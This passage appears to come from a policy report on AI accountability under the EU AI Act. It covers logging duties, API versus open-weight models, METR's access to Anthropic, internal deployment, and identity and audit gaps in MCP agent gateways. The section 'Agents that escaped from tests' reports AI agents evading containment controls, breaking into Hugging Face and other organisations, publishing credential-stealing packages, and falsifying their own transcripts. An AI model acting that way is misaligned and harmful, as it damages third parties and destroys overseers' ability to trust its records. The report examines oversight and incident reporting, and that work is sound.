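Suppose the model mistook the applicant's monthly income for an annual figure and recommended refusal. The default log entry would show only a successful six-second call to a known model. If the software firm had turned on text recording, an investigator could probably see the error, but the firm would then be storing applicants' financial details for at least six months.

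No setting turns on logging for the last three rows. Developers can add their own fields, but only if the people who design the loan system think to include them. Without the application number, the bank may be unable to find the right entry. If the reviewer and the final decision are also missing, nobody can tell from the log whether an employee questioned the recommendation or just accepted it.

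Researchers disagree about whether such a log would break the law. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who should check what. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but finds a stronger basis for fuller records in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The second reading fits the text better, since Article 12 requires logging only for events relevant to its three purposes. But a provider that relied on this reading to keep bare logs could struggle to prove that anyone was able to oversee the system.

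Even a complete transcript may not show which step caused a refusal. Mahale simulated a simple agent with four steps, two of which had no effect on the outcome. Of the other two, the first retrieved a value of 0 or 1, and the second, an action, copied that value nine times in ten and reversed it otherwise. The outcome was the average of the two steps' values. Mahale compared two reasonable ways of finding the decisive step. One was to find the last step at which the outcome could still change, which selected the action in all 60 runs. The other was to change one step at a time while keeping every later random choice the same, which selected the retrieval in 52 of the 60.

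The second method can also miss a step that matters. Suppose the retrieved value is 1 and the action reverses it to 0, giving an average of one half. If the retrieved value is changed to 0, the action becomes 1 and the average is still one half, so the retrieval appears to have had no effect. An investigator can recognise such a case only if the log includes the random choices. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that helps to reproduce those choices, but software records it only when the request sets one. Mahale adds that exact replay depends on whether the model company's servers give the same answer regardless of which other requests they are processing. These results come from a toy model, and Mahale had no working system to test them on, but they show why a bank with good logs of its own might still need the model company's help to explain a decision.

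### The case for and against waiting

The delay gives providers sixteen more months, until the law takes effect in December 2027, to build products around whatever their vendors' tools record by default. Many of those products will qualify for the exemption in Article 111. A standards committee will then find it harder to ask for fuller logs.

On the other hand, an earlier standard might have locked in a poor format, such as one designed for chatbots instead of agents. The first request predated the final law, and Mahale found that the words "agent" and "orchestration" do not appear in the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems. OpenTelemetry has also changed its own default on prompts, which suggests that engineers had not settled what to record either.

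The second argument is good for field names and layouts. If two vendors use different names for a model's answer, an adapter can translate them later, even in old entries. The argument is much weaker for the information itself, because an adapter can't supply an application number or a reviewer's name that nobody recorded. The EU could have postponed the detailed format while requiring providers and deployers to record a few basic facts about each decision and keep them, along with their existing logs, for six months.

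Companies would still have had to find out whether their systems were high-risk, sometimes with no national authority to ask, and some might have paid to change their logs twice. Those are fair reasons to delay fines and full assessments, but they do not explain why the EU also postponed the biometric fields, which are specific enough to follow without a standard. Legislators wrote the requirement that a face-recognition system be able to record who confirmed a match in 2024, but it does not apply under Article 12 until December 2027.

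## Models served through an API and models released as weights

When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders send requests and receive answers without holding a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. A company that starts with an API can publish the weights later, but it cannot get them back once it has. The EU's logging duty covers only the logs that a company controls. A provider that runs a model on its own servers controls the records of every request, but a developer that publishes the weights has no record of what other people do with them.

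### Six demands a law might make

Suppose a company learns, four months after releasing a model, that a certain prompt makes the model write working attack code for water pump controllers. The table lists what a law might then require and how far anyone could comply.

| Demand | Model behind an API | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Yes, down to the account | Only customers of companies that host a copy |
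| Monitor use | Yes, within the provider's retention terms | Only if whoever runs the copy cooperates |
| Report incidents | Yes, if the provider notices them | Mostly a job for whoever runs the copy |
| Correct a fault | For every user at once | For users who install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, within hours | No, except from hosts that obey |
| Allow outside testing | Only with the provider's cooperation | Yes, without anyone's permission |

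An API provider can identify its customers because every request comes through an account, and it can refuse accounts to people who do not prove who they are. In the earlier example, though, the provider may know only the insurer and not the clerk who typed the request. With public weights, a download site can ask for a name, but anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on to others. Regulators could instead require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own. That would miss people who run small models on their own computers or own enough machines to run large ones.

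An API provider can check each request for signs of an attack on water pumps while processing it. When people run downloaded weights, their requests can stay on their own computers. A law can require a bank or hospital that runs an open-weight model to keep logs, but someone planning to attack a waterworks will ignore that requirement.

Incident reports depend on the same records. The API provider can tell a regulator which accounts obtained the attack code and when. The developer of an open-weight model usually hears about an incident from victims, researchers or the press. It may be unable to tell whether its model was involved, because people modify and rename the models they download.

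If a model is served through an API, engineers can correct the fault by blocking the dangerous wording within hours and retraining the model later. Providers often keep several versions running because customers whose software relies on the old model's behaviour may object to losing it, but a regulator could order providers to retire the faulty version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, which careful users will install. People who want the attack code will keep the old version, so for them the replacement rate in the earlier formula is zero. They can also train the correction out of the new version.

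Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An API provider can comply by switching the model off, though customers who depend on it will press for a delay. A developer that has released weights publicly can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it cannot delete copies on private machines. Even limited sharing is hard to undo. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. A provider can also lose control of an API-only model if someone steals the weights.

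In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still run the company's R1 model themselves, because DeepSeek had published the weights under a licence that let anyone use them. The authority was worried about what happened to people's data, and running the model on one's own computer avoids that problem. An order meant to restrict what the model could do would have achieved little.

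Outside testing is easier with public weights. A university group can download the model, test it, retrain it and publish the results without asking anyone. When a model is served through an API, the provider can close a tester's account or use its terms of service to restrict what testers publish.

### What queries can and cannot show

A tester with an ordinary API account can show that a model is able to do something or that it sometimes fails, but showing that a failure never happens is much harder. If a model fails at random in a share *f* of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times daily. Even this bound holds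 only if the tests resemble real requests, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

Testers who can only query a model also can't be sure where an answer came from. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which would not protect anyone if a thief ran the weights elsewhere. The provider can change the model after the test, and could recognise a tester's account and treat it differently. Giving testers more access removes some of these doubts.

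| Access | What a tester can learn | What the tester still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Whether the product does a task or refuses it | What the model would do without the filters |
| API without filters, including the model's reasoning text | What the model can do, and the steps it writes down on the way | Whether the written steps reflect how it reached the answer |
| Weights and hosting systems | How the model behaves after retraining, and whether customers get the version tested | How the company's own staff use it |
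| Internal records and interviews | How fast models improve and when staff began using them | Anything the company did not record or disclose |

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has tried more than one of these. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. An ordinary account would not have been enough, because the public cannot query internal models.

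When METR studied Anthropic later in the year, by contrast, it read records and interviewed staff but did not use the unreleased models. This suited its question of how fast the company's research was moving, which no number of queries to one model could have answered.

### The Commission's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may do this when the provider's answers to an information request are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

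The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what those means can include:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation and set a deadline. It can also specify how fast the system must respond, so a provider cannot meet the requirement by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

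The Commission may order a provider to switch off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. This addresses the worry that a provider might study the tests and prepare for them. It also leaves the provider without its own record if it later disputes how the Commission tested the model.

The rules make less allowance for existing architecture than CALEA did with the words "reasonably available", because they require providers to ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A provider that has no safe way for outsiders to examine its weights will have to build one. But an evaluation under Article 92 cannot cover an old version of the model that the provider has deleted, or logs of staff use that it never kept.

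Finding people to do the evaluations may be difficult. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that few of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous twelve months. The groups with the most experience of frontier models mostly gained it by working with the companies. METR, for example, gives the AI Office technical assistance and receives free use of several companies' models. A strict reading of independence could therefore exclude some of the best-qualified testers.

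The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have used Article 92 against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies it is known to have questioned. In December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### What Anthropic showed METR

METR's work at Anthropic was voluntary on both sides. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free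 use of Anthropic's models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline any request.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

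Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa).

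Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave the same reason and said the material was commercially sensitive, while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The first reason is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material needed to be withheld to avoid speeding up AI research.

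METR's access let it see an estimate that the public could not. Anthropic had stated in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

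Giving a regulator confidential access would avoid part of the conflict over publication. The European Commission must protect business secrets, so Anthropic's concern about competitors seeing the evidence would be a weak reason to withhold it from the Commission. A regulator can also demand access, whereas METR depends on being invited back. But much of METR's best evidence concerned unreleased models, and it is unclear how far EU law covers those.

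### Models used only inside a company

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026). The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows. Legislators tied the duties to market entry, as they do for many products. An unsold car endangers few people, but a company can use an unreleased AI model to write software, run experiments and help build the next model.

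*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how European and American laws treat models that companies use internally. Companies often remove safeguards from these models, including the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because they trust their staff and research goes faster without the safeguards. They may also let the model change code or start training runs. When a company sells API access, its customers, competitors and outside researchers can notice problems, but they can't see a model that is only used internally.

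Kwon and Casper find that the EU AI Act covers more than its market rule suggests, because it also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. An internal agent that maintains a company's commercial software would probably not qualify for that exemption. However, the Act imposes different duties on a model and on a system built from it, and no court has settled what counts as research.

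American lawmakers have dealt with internal use more directly, though not very thoroughly.

| Law | What it covers inside a company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; some incidents within 15 days | The state gets summaries, not the test data behind them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries; some incidents within 72 hours | Developers register, but their internal models do not appear in the register |
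| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Officials could request code, data and weights | No penalty unless the company releases the model |

In both state laws, coverage partly depends on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word that neither law defines.

Internal models are also harder to identify afterwards. A provider gives its API models version names because customers need to know when something changes. Inside the company, engineers can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other systems without announcing a new version. An investigator who asks which model was in use on 3 March may get no clear answer. Recording the date each version becomes available to staff would help and should take little effort. METR used such dates at Anthropic to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

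Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to learn whether a model is capable of it, and the AI Act requires this for the most capable models. If every alarming result led to an investigation, companies might run fewer tests. This is a good reason to treat research more lightly than sales, and it justifies letting developers experiment freely within a closed environment. It is a much weaker reason to exempt an experiment that has already affected somebody else's computers.

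### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of them in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some falsified their transcripts, so even an investigator with full access to the company's records would have had to check the transcripts against other evidence.

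Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had similarly entered the systems of three companies after finding information online and guessing passwords that it treated as part of the exercise. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were already questioning how far the EU's powers reached in such cases.

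OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews' original account, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

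Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc reported two days later that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. If it finds the replies inadequate, it could move from questions to an evaluation under Article 92.

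The main legal dispute is over the exemption for research. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority point out that the incidents happened during tests, when some of the models were not yet on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal scholars cited by LawAI argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement begins only at launch.

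The Hugging Face case is hard to classify under either reading. An internal model that OpenAI says was "not intended for public release" did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement made the whole incident reportable, because the Act covers models that contribute indirectly. By that argument, an identical attack by internal models alone might not have to be reported.

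It is also unclear whether the attack was a "serious incident" at all. The Act's definition requires death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. LawAI supports the Commission's reading because the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about dangerous models. That is a persuasive account of the duty's purpose, but a company facing a fine could fairly ask why legislators didn't write it into the definition.

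OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. California's SB 53 would not reliably have required a report, because it covers the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report such events whether or not they cause harm, and to keep the evidence for five years.

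### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights can point to METR's report as a case where outsiders had to trust METR because Anthropic controlled both the models and the evidence about them. When anyone can download a model, researchers who disagree about its dangers can run the same tests on the same weights, without a company's permission, and find out who is right. The company cannot quietly change the model between tests. An accident investigator can also re-run an old version years after its developer has stopped offering it.

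Open weights help competition too. Several companies can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or data retention terms can move to another and keep using the model. A customer of an API-only model has to accept new terms, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, or change models.

A single provider can also become a gatekeeper. LawAI recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department removed the company from its supply chain. Some will see the refusal as a valuable safeguard, and others as a private company limiting what an elected government may do. The developer of an open-weight model can write similar limits into its licence, but it cannot refuse an individual request.

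These benefits have limits. Weights let researchers study how a model behaves, but they do not include the training data or reveal how the developer uses its unreleased models. METR could not have learned how fast Anthropic's research was moving from one published model. Researchers can also find a serious fault that nobody can remove from existing copies.

### The case for keeping control

The strength of the argument for an API depends on how likely a model is to prove dangerous and how much harm public weights would add. Suppose publishing would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year for five years. Let *p* be the probability that the model proves dangerous, and *h* the extra harm if its weights are then public. Publishing immediately is worth 5 − *ph* on average. If the company instead offers the model through an API for a year, learns whether it is dangerous and publishes it only if it is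 safe, the benefits are worth 4(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when

*h* > 4 + 1/*p*.

With a 10% chance of danger, waiting is worthwhile if the harm would exceed 14 years' worth of benefits. With a 1% chance, the harm would have to exceed 104 years' worth.

This calculation assumes that a year behind an API would reveal the danger, but it might not, because API users cannot retrain the model or remove its filters as freely as an attacker with a copy of the weights could. Outside testers would need to try both before the weights are released, which requires the deeper access that the Commission can now demand. Releasing the weights also adds little harm if people can already download an equally capable model, so the case for waiting is strongest for models much more capable than the best open ones.

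API-only access gives the provider control over a model, but the public benefits only if someone can make the provider use that control. A provider can still run a faulty model for months, keep no useful logs and refuse outside testers. If the law requires identity checks, incident reports and access for evaluators, an API makes it practical for the provider to comply, and legislators can add requirements later.

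A regulator can restrict an open-weight model most effectively before its weights are published. The Commission can order urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. If the model is served through an API, such an order can still stop the service months after launch. Once the weights are public, an order could close the official download page and stop companies in the EU from hosting the model, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

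## Gateways and connection protocols for AI agents

A provider that keeps a model behind an API can see every request, but an AI agent's most important actions may take place in other companies' systems. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as a flight search, a booking system or a payment service. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains that an agent runs in a loop and decides what to do next after each result. One task can therefore leave records with several companies, none of which has a complete record of the task.

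### Booking one trip

Suppose Ana, who works for an engineering firm, asks the firm's travel assistant to book a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday for under €400.

1. The firm's application sends her request through the firm's gateway to a model provider, with a list of the tools the model may use.
2. The model replies that it wants to search for flights. It cannot run the search itself, so the application sends the search through the gateway to a tool server, a program that a travel company runs to offer its services to agents.
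3. The application passes the results back to the model, which picks a flight for €380 and asks to book it.
4. Ana approves the price, and the application sends the booking to the tool server.
5. The travel company reserves the seat and asks a payment firm to charge the engineering firm's card.

If the ticket turns out to be for Wednesday, an investigator needs records from several of these parties to learn who made the mistake.

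| Party | Records it would usually hold | Identifier it may share with another party |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's application | Ana's request and approval | Task number, if it sends one to the gateway |
| Firm's gateway | Time and destination of each call, and whether it went through | Task number, if it receives one |
| Model provider | Prompts and answers, if it retains them | Request number, which it returns to the firm |
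| Travel company's tool server | The search, the booking and their results | Booking reference, which it returns to the firm |
| Payment firm | Amount, merchant, card and time | Payment reference, which it returns to the travel company |

No single identifier joins all five sets of records, but neighbouring parties usually have one in common. The investigator can take the payment reference to the travel company, get the booking reference, and use that to find Ana's request in the application's records. If one party has not saved its reference, the investigator has to match records by time and amount. That works for one €380 ticket, but not if the firm's agents bought forty similar tickets that morning.

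### What a gateway can enforce

The firm's gateway can refuse calls to tools the firm has not approved, cap spending, remove personal details or hold a payment until someone approves it. It can do this only for calls that pass through it and whose purpose it can identify. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect models to tools. In its latest version, each call to a remote server includes the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the message, so a gateway can allow searches and block bookings without opening the message. To enforce Ana's €400 limit, the gateway also needs the price. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog describes a new way for tool servers to select details, which could include a price, to be copied into headers too.

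Whoever builds a gateway has to decide what it records. A bare list of calls takes little space but doesn't show what the agent asked for in each one. Saving the details of each call would show whether the agent asked for Tuesday or Wednesday, but it could also copy passport numbers into the log. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging the exact details of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of each result.

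The builder also has to decide what happens when the gateway fails. It can fail open, which lets requests through unchecked and probably unrecorded, or fail closed, which stops them. Even a gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Failing open may be acceptable for a flight search but is much riskier for a payment, so it makes sense to treat them differently. If a later law required a complete record of payments, engineers could probably make the gateway fail closed by changing a setting. But a firm that had come to rely on agents to pay its suppliers then couldn't pay them whenever the gateway failed.

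User identity is harder to add to a gateway later. The simplest gateways identify requests only by an account key, a secret code that the application attaches to each one. If everyone at a firm uses one travel application with one key, the gateway's log records that the application booked a flight but not which employee the flight was for.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran into this problem when it built a gateway for its employees and their agents. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes an early test in which a call failed because the receiving service saw the tool server's account instead of the engineer's. In another test, an agent proposed a code change on an engineer's behalf, but the change appeared under the agent's own account.

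Snap's engineers then created a token, a digital credential, that names both the original requester and the agent. The gateway lets an agent use a restricted tool for someone only if that person has access to the tool and Snap has also granted the agent access. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and each must first verify that person's identity. The gateway records calls, authorisations and refusals.

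By October 2026, Snap's gateway covered more than 60 tool servers and over 1,100 tools. In one week, employees and an agent called Casper made about 1.6 million calls through it, and automated programs made several million more. The gateway shows that one company can identify both the person and the agent at this scale, at least within its own systems. When an agent uses an outside service, a separate Snap system adds the employee's credentials and makes the request as that employee. The outside company may have no sign that an agent was involved, so an investigator would need Snap's log to find out.

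### The request format that many gateways copy

Many gateways accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own API, whichever company's model will answer. The format spread much as Amazon's storage interface did. A request contains the model's name, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The client sends its account key with the request.

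OpenAI's format also has optional fields for a code representing the end user and for labels that developers choose themselves. A valid request therefore need not identify the person, the agent or the task. Developers can put a gateway in front of an existing application by changing little more than the address and the key, so many applications identify themselves to the gateway only by a key. Developers would have to add a task number to each application separately, as with the insurer's claim identifier.

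### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Before then, each AI vendor had its own incompatible way to connect agents to a company's systems, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Connecting 10 applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate connectors. A shared protocol reduces that to 30 implementations, one for each application and one for each tool.

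Anthropic's competitors soon adopted MCP. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would govern it.

The first version of MCP had no rules for authorisation, which is how a tool server decides what a caller may do. The maintainers later added rules based on OAuth, a widely used standard in which a user approves limited access and the application receives a token instead of the user's password. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes the changes.

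| Version | Rules on authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers could do as they liked |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Each token names the server it is for, so a malicious server cannot collect tokens for other services |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for applications to register, alongside the old one |
| July 2026 | The old way of registering is on its way out; applications must check which service approved their access |

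Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, according to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A server that uses it must reject tokens meant for other servers, but a server that admits everyone also complies with the protocol. *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), by the software vendor Waxell, reports the effect: in May 2026 Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the 7,973 live remote servers they identified, about 3,200, offered tools without any authentication. Some of these may provide only public information such as weather forecasts, so the figure does not show how many are dangerous.

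#### Identity in the current version

The July 2026 version recommends that an application identify itself in every call. In the maintainers' example, the entry is "my-app", version 1.0. This identifies the software but not Ana or the particular agent working for her, and the application could enter any name.

Tokens are better evidence, but the August Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that authorisation is built around a person approving access in a browser. More and more callers are agents that act for an absent user or pass part of their authority to other agents. One of the maintainers' priorities for future versions is a standard way to recognise such agents.

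Approving each tool server separately also makes it hard for a company to know which agents can reach which systems, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* points out. An optional extension to the protocol now lets a company grant and withdraw access centrally, through the system it already uses for staff logins.

#### Audit records in the current version

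Ana's records lack a shared identifier, and the July version could help supply one. It standardizes the field names for a trace identifier, a code passed between systems as they work on a task. According to the Model Context Protocol preview of that version, a trace can start in an application and continue through the tool server to whatever the server contacts next. If the travel company passed Ana's code to the payment firm and both stored it, the investigator could find records of the whole purchase with one search. But the protocol does not require anyone to send, forward or keep the code. Engineers mostly use traces to find faults, so many systems save only a sample and soon delete it.

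The same version removed the session number, which had let a tool server recognise a series of calls from one application. A travel company that wants to connect Ana's search with her booking must now issue its own reference, such as a basket number, or rely on the trace identifier. The maintainers also began to retire the protocol's logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry instead. That feature sent a server's diagnostic messages to the application and was never designed as an audit record, so retiring it should have limited effect on auditing.

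Duraphe's article concludes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has improved access control but has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. This slightly understates what the new trace fields provide but is right about logs, since the protocol does not specify which records a tool server must keep or for how long. Writing about the previous version, the NSA said that many implementations kept minimal logs or none. The protocol's March roadmap listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems companies face. The maintainers expected to address most of these problems through optional extensions, to avoid making the base protocol "heavier for everyone else".

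### Proposals for agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fuller solution before MCP existed. It suggested attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, including its requests to tools. The identifier could link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer, and could carry further information in an "agent card". The paper also proposed keeping logs of agents' activity.

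*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, explains why an OAuth token cannot do this job. A token cannot link what Ana's agent does at the travel company with what it does at a hotel. It also cannot link sub-agents, such as one that finds flights and another that finds rooms, to the agent that created them. An identifier could do both, and could let a company block one harmful agent without blocking others of the same type.

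*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own persistent identifier, because copies that are otherwise identical can do different things. It recommends that companies log the whole chain of actions, including each handover between agents. It suggests deciding in advance who is responsible for a system, so that responsibility does not depend on finding a single decisive actor after something goes wrong.

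The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposed project would study how to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the human authority that delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, was still presenting next steps in November.

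These measures differ most in how many parties have to act.

| Measure | Who has to change |
|---|---|
| Record the person, agent and task for each call at the gateway | The company that deploys the agent |
| Name someone who answers for each agent | The company that deploys the agent |
| Refuse calls that lack a valid token | Each tool server, and any application that cannot yet supply tokens |
| Carry one trace identifier through a whole task | Every party that handles the task |
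| Give agents identifiers that outsiders can verify | The issuers, the companies that run agents and everyone who checks the identifiers |

The engineering firm could adopt the first two measures and benefit immediately, even if no other company did the same. But identifiers that outsiders can verify have the same problem as the better technique in Arthur's example. A travel company gains little by checking identifiers while few agents have them, and developers gain little by obtaining identifiers that nobody checks. Chan and colleagues think that businesses dealing only with agents could start by requiring them. This would be harder for a travel site that also serves people and ordinary software, because it would first have to distinguish agents from its other visitors.

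### How settled the protocol is

On the day of the July release, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement put downloads of the main MCP software kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put them at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. These figures are a poor measure of the number of users, because developers' systems often download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. But Anthropic also listed more than 950 tool servers in its directory, and the NSA already called MCP a de facto standard, so a rival protocol would have to offer large advantages to displace it.

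The contents of the protocol are much less settled. The July version removed the session number and the exchange of messages that opened every connection, so software written only for the new version cannot work with a server that still expects them. The maintainers accepted this incompatibility because sessions tied each application to one machine or forced all the machines to share a store of session data. They also redesigned an experimental feature for long-running tasks that they had introduced eight months earlier, so developers who had built on it had to migrate.

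The maintainers said they did not intend such breaks to become normal. They now promise to announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. According to a November post on the Model Context Protocol blog, they will publish a new version every six months, starting on 30 March 2027.

In Collingridge's terms, the protocol is at an unusually good stage for adding identity and audit rules. The NSA and the maintainers have identified what is missing, and the July release changed the protocol fundamentally despite its very large installed base. But the maintainers made that change because developers wanted it. They have less reason to add better audit records, which, as in Pierson's argument, would mostly benefit others. A new version also doesn't fix tool servers that nobody updates, and the NSA notes that many popular ones no longer have active maintainers.

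Regulators would at least have an obvious organisation to talk to. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) reports that Google moved Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to hand work to one another, into the same foundation in September 2026. But the foundation publishes rules and does not run the servers. A new field could carry the right information, but recipients could still ignore it, as with the advertising consent string.

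### Objections to a mandatory checkpoint

A legislature could require every agent to act through an approved gateway that identifies it and records what it does. Regulators would then have one place to look for evidence and stop a harmful agent.

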